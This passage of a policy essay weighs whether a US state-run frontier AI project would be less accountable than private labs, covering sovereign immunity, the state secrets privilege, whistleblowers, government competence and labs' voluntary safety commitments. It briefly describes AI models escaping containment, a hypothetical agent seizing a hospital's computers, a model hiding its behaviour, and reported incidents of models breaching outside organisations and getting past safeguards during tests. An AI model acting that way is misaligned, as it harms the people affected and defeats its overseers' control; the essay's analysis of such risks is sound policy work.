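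Many families therefore did better with Congress than with the courts, and a state AI project might also compensate people generously. But the first payments came about thirty years after the last of these tests, and the money came from the Treasury, so the payments can't have made anyone at the test site more careful.

A state AI project would probably get the same legal treatment. The appeals court stressed that officials had weighed public safety against what they saw as a national necessity, and it refused to second-guess them. People who want a state project in order to beat China make a similar claim of national necessity.

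### Suing the contractors

A state project might hire the existing labs as contractors, as the Manhattan Project hired DuPont. The patient could then sue the contractor, because the Federal Tort Claims Act does not make contractors immune. Contractors have a narrower defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which a Marine pilot's father blamed the design of a helicopter's escape hatch for his son's drowning after a crash. A supplier is not liable for a design flaw if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers it knew of.

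In April 2026 the Supreme Court refused to extend this defence in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. A Taliban operative working for a contractor on an American base in Afghanistan had built a bomb with tools he borrowed there and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army blamed the contractor for failing to supervise the man as instructed. By six votes to three, the justices let Hencely sue. They held that contractors have a defence only when the government told them to do the thing that caused the harm, and that working in a war zone doesn't give them a general immunity.

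This would help the patient, because nobody can write precise specifications for how a frontier model will behave. Officials might set a deadline and list the abilities they wanted, while the contractor chose how to train and contain the model. If the contractor contained it badly, *Boyle* probably wouldn't protect the company. The Supreme Court gave the similar example of a buyer who specifies only an air conditioner's cooling capacity, which doesn't stop the manufacturer from adding a safety feature.

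But suppose the contractor warned the project's director that the test was unsafe, and she ordered it to go ahead anyway. The contractor could say that it had followed orders, and the government could say that she had made a policy decision. The patient might get nothing from either, even though the contractor and the director had both known about the danger.

The government can also promise to pay a contractor's legal costs and damages. A 1958 law lets defence agencies make such promises, called indemnities, for unusually dangerous work, and nuclear contractors have similar protection. In *McKay v. United States* (1983), the Tenth Circuit allowed claims against the government and two contractors, Dow and Rockwell, for radioactive contamination near Rocky Flats, a bomb factory in Colorado. Nearby landowners sued both companies in a separate case in 1990 and settled for $375 million in 2016.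 The Energy Department had indemnified the companies, so taxpayers bore the cost. An indemnity helps victims by ensuring that someone can pay them, but it also removes much of the contractor's financial reason to prevent the accident.

### The report on the Waycross crash

Even if the law let the patient sue, she would need evidence, and most of the evidence in a state project would be classified. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence from a court by claiming that its release would endanger national security. The Supreme Court formally recognized the privilege in a case about an air crash.

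In October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the thirteen people on board. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to show it to them or even to the trial judge, but offered to let them question the surviving crew about anything that wasn't classified. The judge ruled for the widows. The government appealed to the Supreme Court and won in *U.S. v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the justices upheld the Air Force's refusal without reading the report. The widows then settled for 75 percent of what the trial judge had awarded them, or $170,000 in total, according to the ABA Journal's *A state secrets doctrine is born on March 9, 1953*.

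The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the families said the report blamed the crash on errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew, and that the secret equipment had nothing to do with the crash. The investigators had found that the Air Force failed to make changes it had ordered to reduce the risk of engine fires. Justice Neil Gorsuch later wrote that the report held no state secrets, "only convincing proof of governmental negligence". Fisher argues in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege* that the executive branch misled the courts.

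The government may have had reason to keep some lines of the accident report secret, but a judge who read it could have removed those lines and given the widows the rest. When the families tried to reopen the settlement, they lost in the Third Circuit (*Herring v. United States*, 2005). The court noted that the report named the squadron running the project and said the plane had to be able to drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. It thought these details, which look harmless today, might have interested a Soviet spy. It also held that the Air Force's secrecy claim could reasonably be read to cover the workings of the B-29 itself.

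The privilege would be especially hard on the patient when combined with the discretionary function exception. She could easily prove that the agent had injured her, but her case would depend on whether someone broke a specific rule, and she could probably learn that only from the project's logs. The government could claim the logs were secret and then argue that she had failed to show any rule was broken. She might have to rely on a witness willing to describe the accident without revealing anything classified.

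The government also claims the privilege more often than it used to. It did so 16 times between 1961 and 1980 and at least 49 times between 2001 and 2021, according to figures in Justice Gorsuch's dissent in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a Supreme Court case about a detainee whom the CIA had tortured. Gorsuch wanted to let the detainee question two CIA contractors about his treatment, but the majority ended the case. The government has also claimed the privilege for subjects that seem much less secret than a bomber. In March 2025 the Trump administration used it to avoid giving a judge details of deportation flights (Faulders and Charalambous, 2025, *Administration invokes state secrets privilege to shield info on deportation flights*).

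In 2026 the Supreme Court had a chance to clarify when secrecy should end a lawsuit, but it didn't decide the question. Muslims in California had sued over FBI surveillance in 2011, and an appeals court let some of their claims continue even though part of the evidence was secret, as Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* explains. In April the justices cancelled that ruling and told the trial court to consider new facts, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga*. The case has still not gone to trial.

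### State AI laws stop at the federal government

Three states have passed safety laws for frontier labs. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect in January 2027. In Illinois, large developers must also have a yearly independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

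A private lab would have to report the hospital accident. New York counts losing control of a model as a "critical safety incident" if it injures someone, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The lab would have 72 hours to report such an incident in New York or Illinois and 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* notes that the Illinois law doesn't let individuals sue for violations. But a lab's published framework could help the patient, because her lawyers could compare it with what the lab did.

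None of this would bind a project run by federal employees. All three laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Removing the exclusion would make little difference, because the Constitution stops states from regulating the federal government unless Congress agrees. In 1920 the Supreme Court held that Maryland could not even require a federal mail driver to get a state driving licence.

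Contractors are less protected from state law than the federal government itself. The justices noted in *Hencely* that states can regulate federal contractors like any other company unless a federal law prevents it. Illinois might be able to audit a lab that worked for the federal project, at least on matters the federal government had not decided. But a state can't make a company publish classified information, and Congress could exempt the project's contractors altogether.

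These laws are modest even for private labs. California can fine a lab at most $1 million per violation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The article also notes that a 2025 presidential order suggests several ways to attack such laws. The states might therefore lose much of this power even without consolidation. By accepting consolidation, advocates would give up new laws that legislators could still strengthen.

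### Speaking out

The patient might never learn why the agent escaped unless someone inside the project told her. Employees of private labs can speak fairly freely if they are willing to lose their jobs, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic with a public warning. Labs can enforce confidentiality agreements and sue over trade secrets, but they worry about how that looks. In 2024 journalists revealed that former OpenAI employees could lose their shares for criticizing the company, and OpenAI then dropped those terms.

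SB 53 bars labs from punishing employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to their superiors, the state attorney general or federal authorities. It also requires the largest labs to let staff report problems anonymously. It does not protect employees who go to the press.

An employee of a classified project would also have official ways to complain. If an intelligence agency ran the project, she could take an urgent concern to its inspector general, an internal watchdog, who would have 14 days to decide whether it was credible. The head of the agency would then have seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. A lab employee has no comparable route to a body that can cut off her employer's money. The official route can work well. In 2019 a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president reached Congress within about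 six weeks, although the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it, and it led to Trump's impeachment. But the following spring, Trump fired the inspector general who had handled it.

An employee who went further would risk much more than she would in a company. The project could take away her security clearance, which would end her career in the field, and courts rarely review that decision. If she gave secret information to a reporter, she could face up to ten years in prison on each count under the Espionage Act of 1917, and she couldn't argue in her defence that the public needed to know. Thomas Drake, an official at the National Security Agency, had helped with an internal investigation of a wasteful surveillance programme before he spoke to a journalist. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies. A year later they dropped all ten charges and he pleaded guilty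 to a misdemeanour, but he had already lost his career.

Resigning wouldn't free her to speak, either. People who leave secret programmes usually have to let officials review anything they write about their work. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, give up all his earnings from a book he had published without permission, even though the government did not claim it contained classified information. If Coxon had worked for a state project, officials could have asked to read his warning before he published it.

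Journalists have strong legal protection. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and some of the most important reporting of the past fifty years has exposed classified programmes. This is a good reason to doubt that a state project could hide a major scandal forever, but secrecy can delay a story for a long time. The New York Times held back its report on warrantless wiretapping for more than a year because the Bush administration said publishing it would endanger the country. If a private lab made the same request, a newspaper would probably report the request itself.

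### Checks that apply only to governments

Defenders of a state project can answer that the Constitution forbids the government to punish people for their opinions or search their homes without good reason, but doesn't apply to private companies. If a state project secretly cut off its critics' access to a powerful model, they could ask a judge to stop it, whereas they might have no legal remedy against a private lab that did the same. Sovereign immunity would not block their lawsuit, because Congress has waived it for most lawsuits that seek an order instead of money. The California ruling in Anthropic's favour shows that judges will sometimes issue such orders even when the Pentagon objects.

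People can only challenge what they know about. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit against a surveillance law because the journalists, lawyers and human rights groups who brought it could not prove that the government was listening to them. The law kept that information secret. If a state project used AI to watch or manipulate people, they could face the same problem.

The Freedom of Information Act has a similar weakness. It lets anyone request federal records but exempts properly classified ones, which would probably include almost everything worth knowing about a state project's models. No equivalent law covers companies, so a state project would still look more open on paper.

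Congress is a stronger check. It can summon the heads of private labs, but a state project would also depend on Congress for money every year. In 2003, after an outcry in the press, Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon plan to search Americans' records for signs of terrorism. Congress has no such direct way to stop a profitable company. If Trump started a project under the new Democratic Congress, it would face hostile committees from its first day. But Congress let some of the research behind Total Information Awareness continue under the classified budget, where few members could follow it.

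Oversight of secret programmes can also come too late. The CIA began torturing detainees in 2002, but the Senate's intelligence committee did not publish its findings until December 2014. The report was thorough, and Gorsuch relied on it heavily in his dissent. But even an excellent report on a frontier AI project could not help prevent the accident it described if it came twelve years late.

Inspectors general work faster because they are already inside the agency and can demand its records. They could probably learn more about a government project than a government auditor could about a private lab. But they lack job security. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A judge ruled in September that the firings were illegal but did not reinstate them. The defence secretary can also block an investigation on national security grounds, though Congress must be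 told.

On paper, then, a state project would answer to more people than a private lab does. But most of those people depend on the president to tolerate them or on officials to tell them the truth, while a court hearing a claim against a private lab depends on neither.

### Which accidents liability prevents

How much the loss of lawsuits would matter depends on whether the fear of being sued makes developers more careful, as it seems to for some harms. After parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their teenage son's suicide, the company introduced parental controls within weeks. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, barred minors from open-ended conversations with them that November, after several families had sued. Both companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press, so the lawsuits may not have been the only cause.

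Evidence from medicine is less encouraging. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied military hospitals, where the *Feres* rule prevents active-duty soldiers from suing over bad treatment but their families can sue. They found that doctors spent about 5 percent less on inpatients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to the patients' health. The threat of lawsuits apparently raised spending without making patients safer. Doctors have insurance and strong professional norms, though, so liability may matter more to a lab that is racing its rivals.

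Liability only weakly deters private labs from risking the worst accidents, because no company can pay more than it has and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion and a certain kind of disaster would cost the world $20 trillion. A $3 billion safeguard that cut the chance of this disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 percent would save the world $20 billion in expected losses, but it would save the lab at most $1 billion in expected damages. The threat of lawsuits alone would therefore not give the lab enough reason to buy it.

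A government can pay far more than a company can, but paying doesn't hurt the people who made the mistake. Damages under the Federal Tort Claims Act usually come from a permanent Treasury fund, not the responsible agency's budget, so the project might keep all its chips and researchers even if the patient won.

Liability therefore works best on private companies and on harms of moderate size that lawyers can trace to a particular product, such as the injury at the hospital. Consolidation would remove much of the pressure that liability puts on labs. For someone who mainly fears catastrophe, that loss would matter only if small and large accidents have the same causes. They may well, since an agent that escapes and takes over a hospital's computers could do much worse if it were more capable. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging labs punitive damages when a small accident could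 easily have been a catastrophe, so that they pay for the risk as well as the injury. Courts could not award such damages against a federal project, because the Federal Tort Claims Act forbids them.

The treatment of whistleblowers probably matters more for preventing loss of control than the rules on damages. A lawsuit for damages has to wait until someone is hurt, while an engineer who sees a model hiding its behaviour can raise the alarm before it escapes. If she went public, she would risk her job and perhaps a lawsuit at a private lab, but prison in a classified project. Raising the alarm without going public would require an inspector general or a congressional committee to take her seriously in time.

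## Would the state run a frontier AI project less competently?

Many critics of consolidation think government officials would be worse at running a frontier AI project than the labs' own managers. They tend to treat four different claims as one: that the state can't hire the right people, that it manages complex engineering badly, that its leaders understand AI risk less well, and that its priorities change with elections. A government could have any one of these problems without the others, and some would be much easier for Congress to fix.

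### What the government can pay

Federal pay is very low by the standards of frontier labs. *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (Kupor, 2025), written by a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, gives the limits for 2026. The maximum salary on the ordinary federal pay scale is $197,200. Senior scientists can earn a salary of up to $228,000, and bonuses and other payments can bring their total to at most $292,300, the vice president's salary.

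OpenAI pays its research scientists a base salary of $245,000 to $685,000, according to Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed*, which relied on federal filings for foreign hires. Employees also receive shares, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the average award at about $1.5 million. OpenAI's British accounts show that its 110 staff there received about $3.1 million each in 2025, more than twice the previous year's average, according to Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). That is over ten times the most a federal scientist can receive, although about two-thirds of it was in shares, which could lose their value. Anthropic's British staff cost almost £560,000 each in 2024, including pensions and social security, according to City AM's calculation in *Anthropic*.

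Officials admit that pay is an obstacle to hiring. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the experts who test models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants talented people to come into government for "tours of duty". That might suit someone who tests models for a year or two, but a state project would need the people who train them to stay longer. Citizenship is another obstacle, since most federal jobs are open only to Americans. OpenAI recruited more than 60 people from abroad in the last quarter of 2025.

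Congress could remove the pay limits. It has exempted the Tennessee Valley Authority, which has paid its chief executives several million dollars a year. Voters might object to paying thousands of AI researchers that much, but the cost would be small compared with the cost of the chips.

### Two government institutes

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests frontier models, and the British one has been much more successful. The AI Security Institute, in London, lists £66 million in annual funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, even though British civil service pay is also far below what the labs offer. Some good researchers will therefore work for a government if the work interests them. In October the government promised the institute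 another £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), and the budget included the money (ITPro, *Autumn Budget 2026*, 2026).

Congress gives the American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), $10 million a year, unchanged from the two previous years. A temporary loan brings this to about $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The White House has asked for $27 million for 2027. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. To match Britain as a share of government spending, the United States would have to spend $850 million.

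The centre employs some of the best technical people in Washington, according to Transformer, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But besides its money problems, it has struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The White House had discovered that he used to work for Anthropic, according to the Washington Post, as cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the centre had no permanent leader as of November.

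In June the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its test results. On 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports of this order. The centre had apparently tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the administration put export controls on them, but Transformer found little sign that the test results had influenced the decision. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found.

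The American government can therefore hire good people, but it has made poor use of them. This problem is partly specific to one administration and may improve. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, three of the centre's senior officials are due to move closer to the president's AI advisers. They might have more influence there, though critics quoted by ABC News worry that their findings will become political.

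The British institute shows that a state can hire people who understand frontier models, but testing models that others have built is much easier than building them, which a state project would have to do. OpenAI employs about 4,000 people to build and sell its models.

### Keeping the same engineers in place

A state project wouldn't have to put its researchers on the federal payroll. During the Second World War, the Army paid the University of California to run the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the atomic bomb. The Energy Department still owns 16 national laboratories that universities or companies run. At a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the site, sets the goals and pays the costs plus a fee. The contractor employs the staff and manages the daily work. When the government changes contractors, as it did at Los Alamos in 2006 and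 2018, most of the staff keep their jobs.

The government could do the same with frontier AI. It could buy or lease the data centres and pay the existing labs to run them, so the engineers could keep their current jobs. This would solve much of the hiring problem, but pay would still be difficult. Federal law limits how much of each employee's pay most contractors can charge to the government, and in 2025 the limit was about $670,000. That would cover nearly all of OpenAI's base salaries, but not the shares its employees also receive. Those shares are valuable because investors expect the company to sell AI at a profit, so the shares would lose much of their value if the project stopped it from selling. The government would have to replace them, perhaps with large bonuses for staying.

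This arrangement also keeps the engineers but not the managers' independence. A government director would decide what to train and when, and would have to get several rival teams to work together. Google managed something similar when it merged its two AI research groups in 2023, but both already belonged to Google.

Progress in AI also depends on thousands of small decisions, such as which experiments to run first and how to find the fault in a failed training run. Nobody knows in advance which managers will make these decisions best. With several labs, a country can benefit from whichever turns out to be run best, and staff can leave the others. A single state project would depend on one set of managers, with no other lab to fall back on if they were bad.

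### Cost, speed and submarines

The critics have strong evidence that government projects cost more. In 2011 NASA estimated that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket by NASA's usual methods would have cost about $4 billion, while SpaceX had spent about $300 million. NASA's rules and contracts added a great deal of cost that a company in a hurry could avoid. The evidence on safety is mixed, because the American government has one of the best records of any organization and also one of the most notorious.

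The Navy's reactor programme has a good record. Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer, led it for more than three decades, until 1982. One office was responsible for every reactor from design to disposal. Rickover interviewed every officer who applied, and crews trained on working reactors ashore before they went to sea. His representatives in the shipyards and laboratories reported directly to him, and captains had to write to him about their problems. He also joined the first sea trials of nearly every nuclear submarine, so his own safety depended on how well they were built.

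By the programme's own account, its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident since the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, put to sea in 1955. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. When no accidents have occurred, a common statistical rule is to divide 3 by the number of trials, which here gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 2,300 per reactor-year. That is still very good, though outsiders have to take some of the record on trust because much of the detail is secret.

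Two of the Navy's nuclear submarines sank, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, killing 228 people. The Navy doesn't blame the reactor for either loss. But investigators thought flooding had probably made *Thresher*'s reactor shut down, leaving the crew without the power to reach the surface, and the naval reactor programme later let crews restart reactors faster. Shutting down a reactor can be deadly at sea even when it would be safe on land, and the operators of an AI system that runs a hospital or a power grid could face a similar choice between the danger of shutting it down and the danger of leaving it running.

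Rickover's success doesn't show that military organizations in general run reactors safely. In 1961 an accident at a small Army reactor in Idaho killed three operators, and reactor accidents on Soviet submarines killed sailors in 1961 and 1985.

### Challenger and Columbia

The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights killed everyone on board. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped past them. A presidential commission led by former secretary of state William Rogers found that NASA had seen heat damage to these seals as early as the second flight, in 1981, but kept flying and came to treat the damage as acceptable.

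The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the private company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the coldest at which a Shuttle had flown. After NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Nobody had invited a safety specialist to the discussion, and the officials with the final say never heard about the engineers' advice. The commission that investigated the disaster also blamed an unrealistic schedule. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990.

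On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing while the Shuttle was in orbit, but managers turned them down. The wing failed during re-entry on 1 February. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, foam had come off on at least 65 of the 79 earlier flights for which there were pictures, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. They were also in a hurry to finish their part of the International Space Station by February 2004, and NASA had sent them a screensaver that counted down to the date.

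| | Naval reactors | Space Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| In operation | 1955 to today | 1981 to 2011 |
| Experience | More than 7,000 reactor-years | 135 flights |
| Major accidents | No reactor accidents | 2 Shuttles lost, 14 deaths |
| Who could stop work on safety grounds | An office with its own technical authority | Managers who were also responsible for the schedule |
| Leadership | One head for over 30 years, then eight-year terms | Administrators who usually left with the president |

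### What made the difference

The Columbia board compared NASA with the Navy's Naval Reactors programme. It admired how the programme encouraged disagreement, and noted that since 1996 the programme had taught more than 5,000 of its staff about the *Challenger* accident. The board wanted NASA to create a technical authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to decide when the Shuttle could depart from its safety requirements.

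The most important difference was probably who had the burden of proof. Before both Shuttle accidents, managers would not change their plans unless engineers could show that something was dangerous. The engineers couldn't, because the evidence was incomplete and, in *Columbia*'s case, the managers had refused to collect more. Rickover's staff expected the builders to show that a reactor was safe. A safety case likewise requires the people who want to go ahead to show that it is safe to do so.

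Rickover also held the job for a long time. After he retired, President Reagan's order gave the programme's director an eight-year term, and Congress later made the arrangement permanent. A director who expects to stay that long will probably have to deal with the results of a shortcut. The director also works for both the Navy and the Energy Department, so no admiral can simply order a reactor into service.

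Rickover's naval reactor programme and the Space Shuttle programme both relied on contractors, so the use of contractors doesn't explain why their safety records differ. Westinghouse and General Electric ran Rickover's laboratories, while Thiokol's managers gave way to NASA, an important customer, over the Challenger launch. A contractor-operated AI laboratory could resemble either programme.

The last difference, in how settled the technology is, is less encouraging. Naval reactors are fairly settled. The Navy put one design into nearly a hundred submarines and improved it slowly, using physics its engineers understood well. The Shuttle was an experimental machine that NASA treated as a routine one. Frontier AI is more like the Shuttle, or worse, because each model is new and nobody fully understands how any of them work. Rickover's methods would still help, but they might not come close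 to matching his record.

A state AI project could have some of his advantages if Congress wrote them into law. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scale up training by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. She wants these reporting thresholds to be well below the level of danger that would stop development. NASA had no such margin for the Shuttle's seals or foam. It had not agreed on how much damage would ground the Shuttle, and each safe landing made the damage seem more normal.

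The present administration would have to change its habits to run a frontier AI project the way Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. Rickover stayed for more than thirty years, while the US government's AI testing centre lost two directors in four months. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, which grants waivers monthly, is close to the opposite of an independent technical authority.

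### Who understands the danger?

Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, whereas most frontier labs' chief executives have warned about the danger for years. The rest of the government has also been slow to catch up. IFP found that the agency responsible for defending American infrastructure against hackers still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

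Some officials are more careful than the president. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor insists that the government should check the companies' safety claims for itself. He also argues that slowing down would not stop America's adversaries from advancing. A lab executive might give the same reason for not slowing down, so officials and executives may not differ much on this point.

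Governments can also become better informed about AI risk. In Britain, for example, the institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. And understanding a risk doesn't guarantee acting on it. Lab executives know far more than most politicians about how their models could escape control, but they also have far more money at stake if development slows.

### Changing governments

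Government priorities change with elections, at least in the United States. The American AI Safety Institute began under President Biden in 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and gave it a mandate more focused on national security and foreign AI. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A change of president can also disrupt large engineering projects. President Obama cancelled Constellation, his predecessor's plan to return astronauts to the Moon, after NASA had spent about $9 billion on it.

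A state project that began in mid-2027 would have about a year and a half before a new president took office in January 2029. A new president who cared less about safety could dismiss the director and shorten the tests. But a more cautious president could also slow down a reckless project, and voters can't replace the head of a private lab.

Some government programmes survive a change of party. Britain's AI Security Institute opened under a Conservative government, and Labour has kept it and given it more money. Naval Reactors has outlasted a dozen presidents. Each does work that both parties want done and few voters argue about. A state AI project would control the most valuable technology in the world, so politicians would be much less likely to leave it alone.

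Private labs aren't always stable either. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back in charge within five days.

### The labs' own accidents

The events of 2026 also make it harder to claim that the labs are good at containing their models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had misconfigured the tests, which dated back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google also disclosed this year that their models had entered outside organizations during tests. Including the attack on Hugging Face, these incidents involved models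 from four leading developers.

In September it emerged, according to The Straits Times, that one of OpenAI's models had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. Infobae reported that one of the company's safety leaders resigned in October and called its internal culture "broken".

These companies can afford to hire almost anyone they want, so better pay alone evidently doesn't prevent such accidents. Anthropic's staff made a mistake in setting up a test that a second engineer with a checklist might have caught. Rickover's programme had many such checks, and private labs could copy them without help from the state.

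It is harder to say whether a government would have done better. The labs run a huge number of tests, but outsiders don't know how many, so they can't calculate an accident rate to compare with the Navy's or NASA's. The companies also disclosed these accidents, some of which a classified project might have kept secret. The evidence suggests that private labs are much better than any government at building frontier models, and that nobody has yet shown much skill at containing them.

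### Would a slower project be a safer one?

A badly run state project might take longer to build dangerous systems, which some safety advocates would welcome. Pooling several labs' chips would speed the project up, but bureaucracy and staff departures could easily cancel out that advantage. Someone who thinks AI is moving much too fast might therefore support consolidation because they expect the state to be incompetent.

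Incompetence also slows down safety work. Suppose a well-run lab would build a dangerous system in 24 months and learn how to control it in 30. The system would be dangerous for 6 months. If a badly run project took 50% longer to do everything, it would build the system in 36 months and learn to control it in 45, so the delay would lengthen the dangerous period to 9 months.

If outside researchers still found the method in 30 months, the project would have it half a year before it built the system, and its slowness would have helped a great deal. Whether a slow project is safer depends partly on whether safety research outside it continues at full speed. Classification would make that pace much harder to maintain.

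Bad managers also make mistakes unrelated to speed. They may guard the weights poorly or accidentally connect a test to the internet. If someone stole a model from a slow project, a faster and less careful group could continue developing it.

Falling behind schedule can make a project more dangerous. The Shuttle programme never came close to its target of 24 flights a year, and its managers took risks because they were late. Officials who had promised the president a victory over China would be under even more pressure if their project fell behind, and might skip tests to catch up.

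A deliberate slowdown would be much safer than an accidental one, because the people in charge could hold back new models while safety researchers kept working and security staff kept protecting the weights. But only a competent organization whose leaders want to slow down could do that.

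## Would voluntary commitments and public pressure stop working?

Leaders who would rather press on may still slow down if they have promised to, or if they would otherwise lose customers, staff or money. Private labs have made many such promises and face many such pressures. Critics of consolidation argue that a state project would face very few of these pressures, because nobody could stop buying from it or leave it for a rival. How much that matters depends on what the promises and pressures have achieved so far.

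### What a company can lose

Customers often act fastest. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, within days of releasing it because users complained that it flattered them and praised foolish plans. But customers don't always want the safer product. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its chatbot that August, users who had grown attached to the model protested, and the company quickly brought it back for subscribers. A state project's customers would mostly be other parts of the government. They could complain to its director or to the president, but they couldn't switch to another supplier.

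Investors want growth, so they usually push a lab to move faster. They also dislike scandals, especially just before a company goes public, when it has to disclose its main risks to potential shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public in the summer of 2026. In a state project, Congress would take the investors' place. It could cut the budget after an accident, though members who had voted for the project to beat China might raise it instead.

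Insurers could reward safety by charging careful labs less, but so far they have mostly tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary policies. Insurers can't offer lower premiums to labs they won't cover. The federal government generally pays for its own losses instead of insuring against them, so consolidation would remove what little pressure insurers now exert.

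Staff have more power than any of these groups, because a lab depends on a fairly small number of researchers whom its rivals want to hire. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic the same month. Recruits have similar power when several labs want them. But employees don't always use this power for safety. In November 2023, OpenAI staff threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back.

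A researcher who quit a state project would probably have to give up frontier work. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. Officials told him not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues, and the work continued without him. Potential recruits would have more influence than staff, at least at first, because the project would need thousands of people who could still refuse to join.

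Reputation restrains a lab mostly because looking reckless makes it harder to hire staff and sell products. Voters can remove a government that looks reckless, but they judge it on many things at once and may know very little about a classified project.

### The promises that labs rewrote

Most frontier labs have published a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities a model might develop and the safeguards the lab will use if it does. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would each publish one. The frameworks are voluntary commitments, so the companies can change them.

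In its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026. It would now consider delaying a dangerous model only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company reasoned that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and set the pace. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

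The new version took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum about military uses of Claude. Anthropic refused to give way on surveillance and autonomous weapons, at a cost it estimates in the billions, so a company can keep an expensive promise under great pressure. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause because it had come to believe that pausing alone would achieve nothing, and customers or recruits would find it hard to change that belief.

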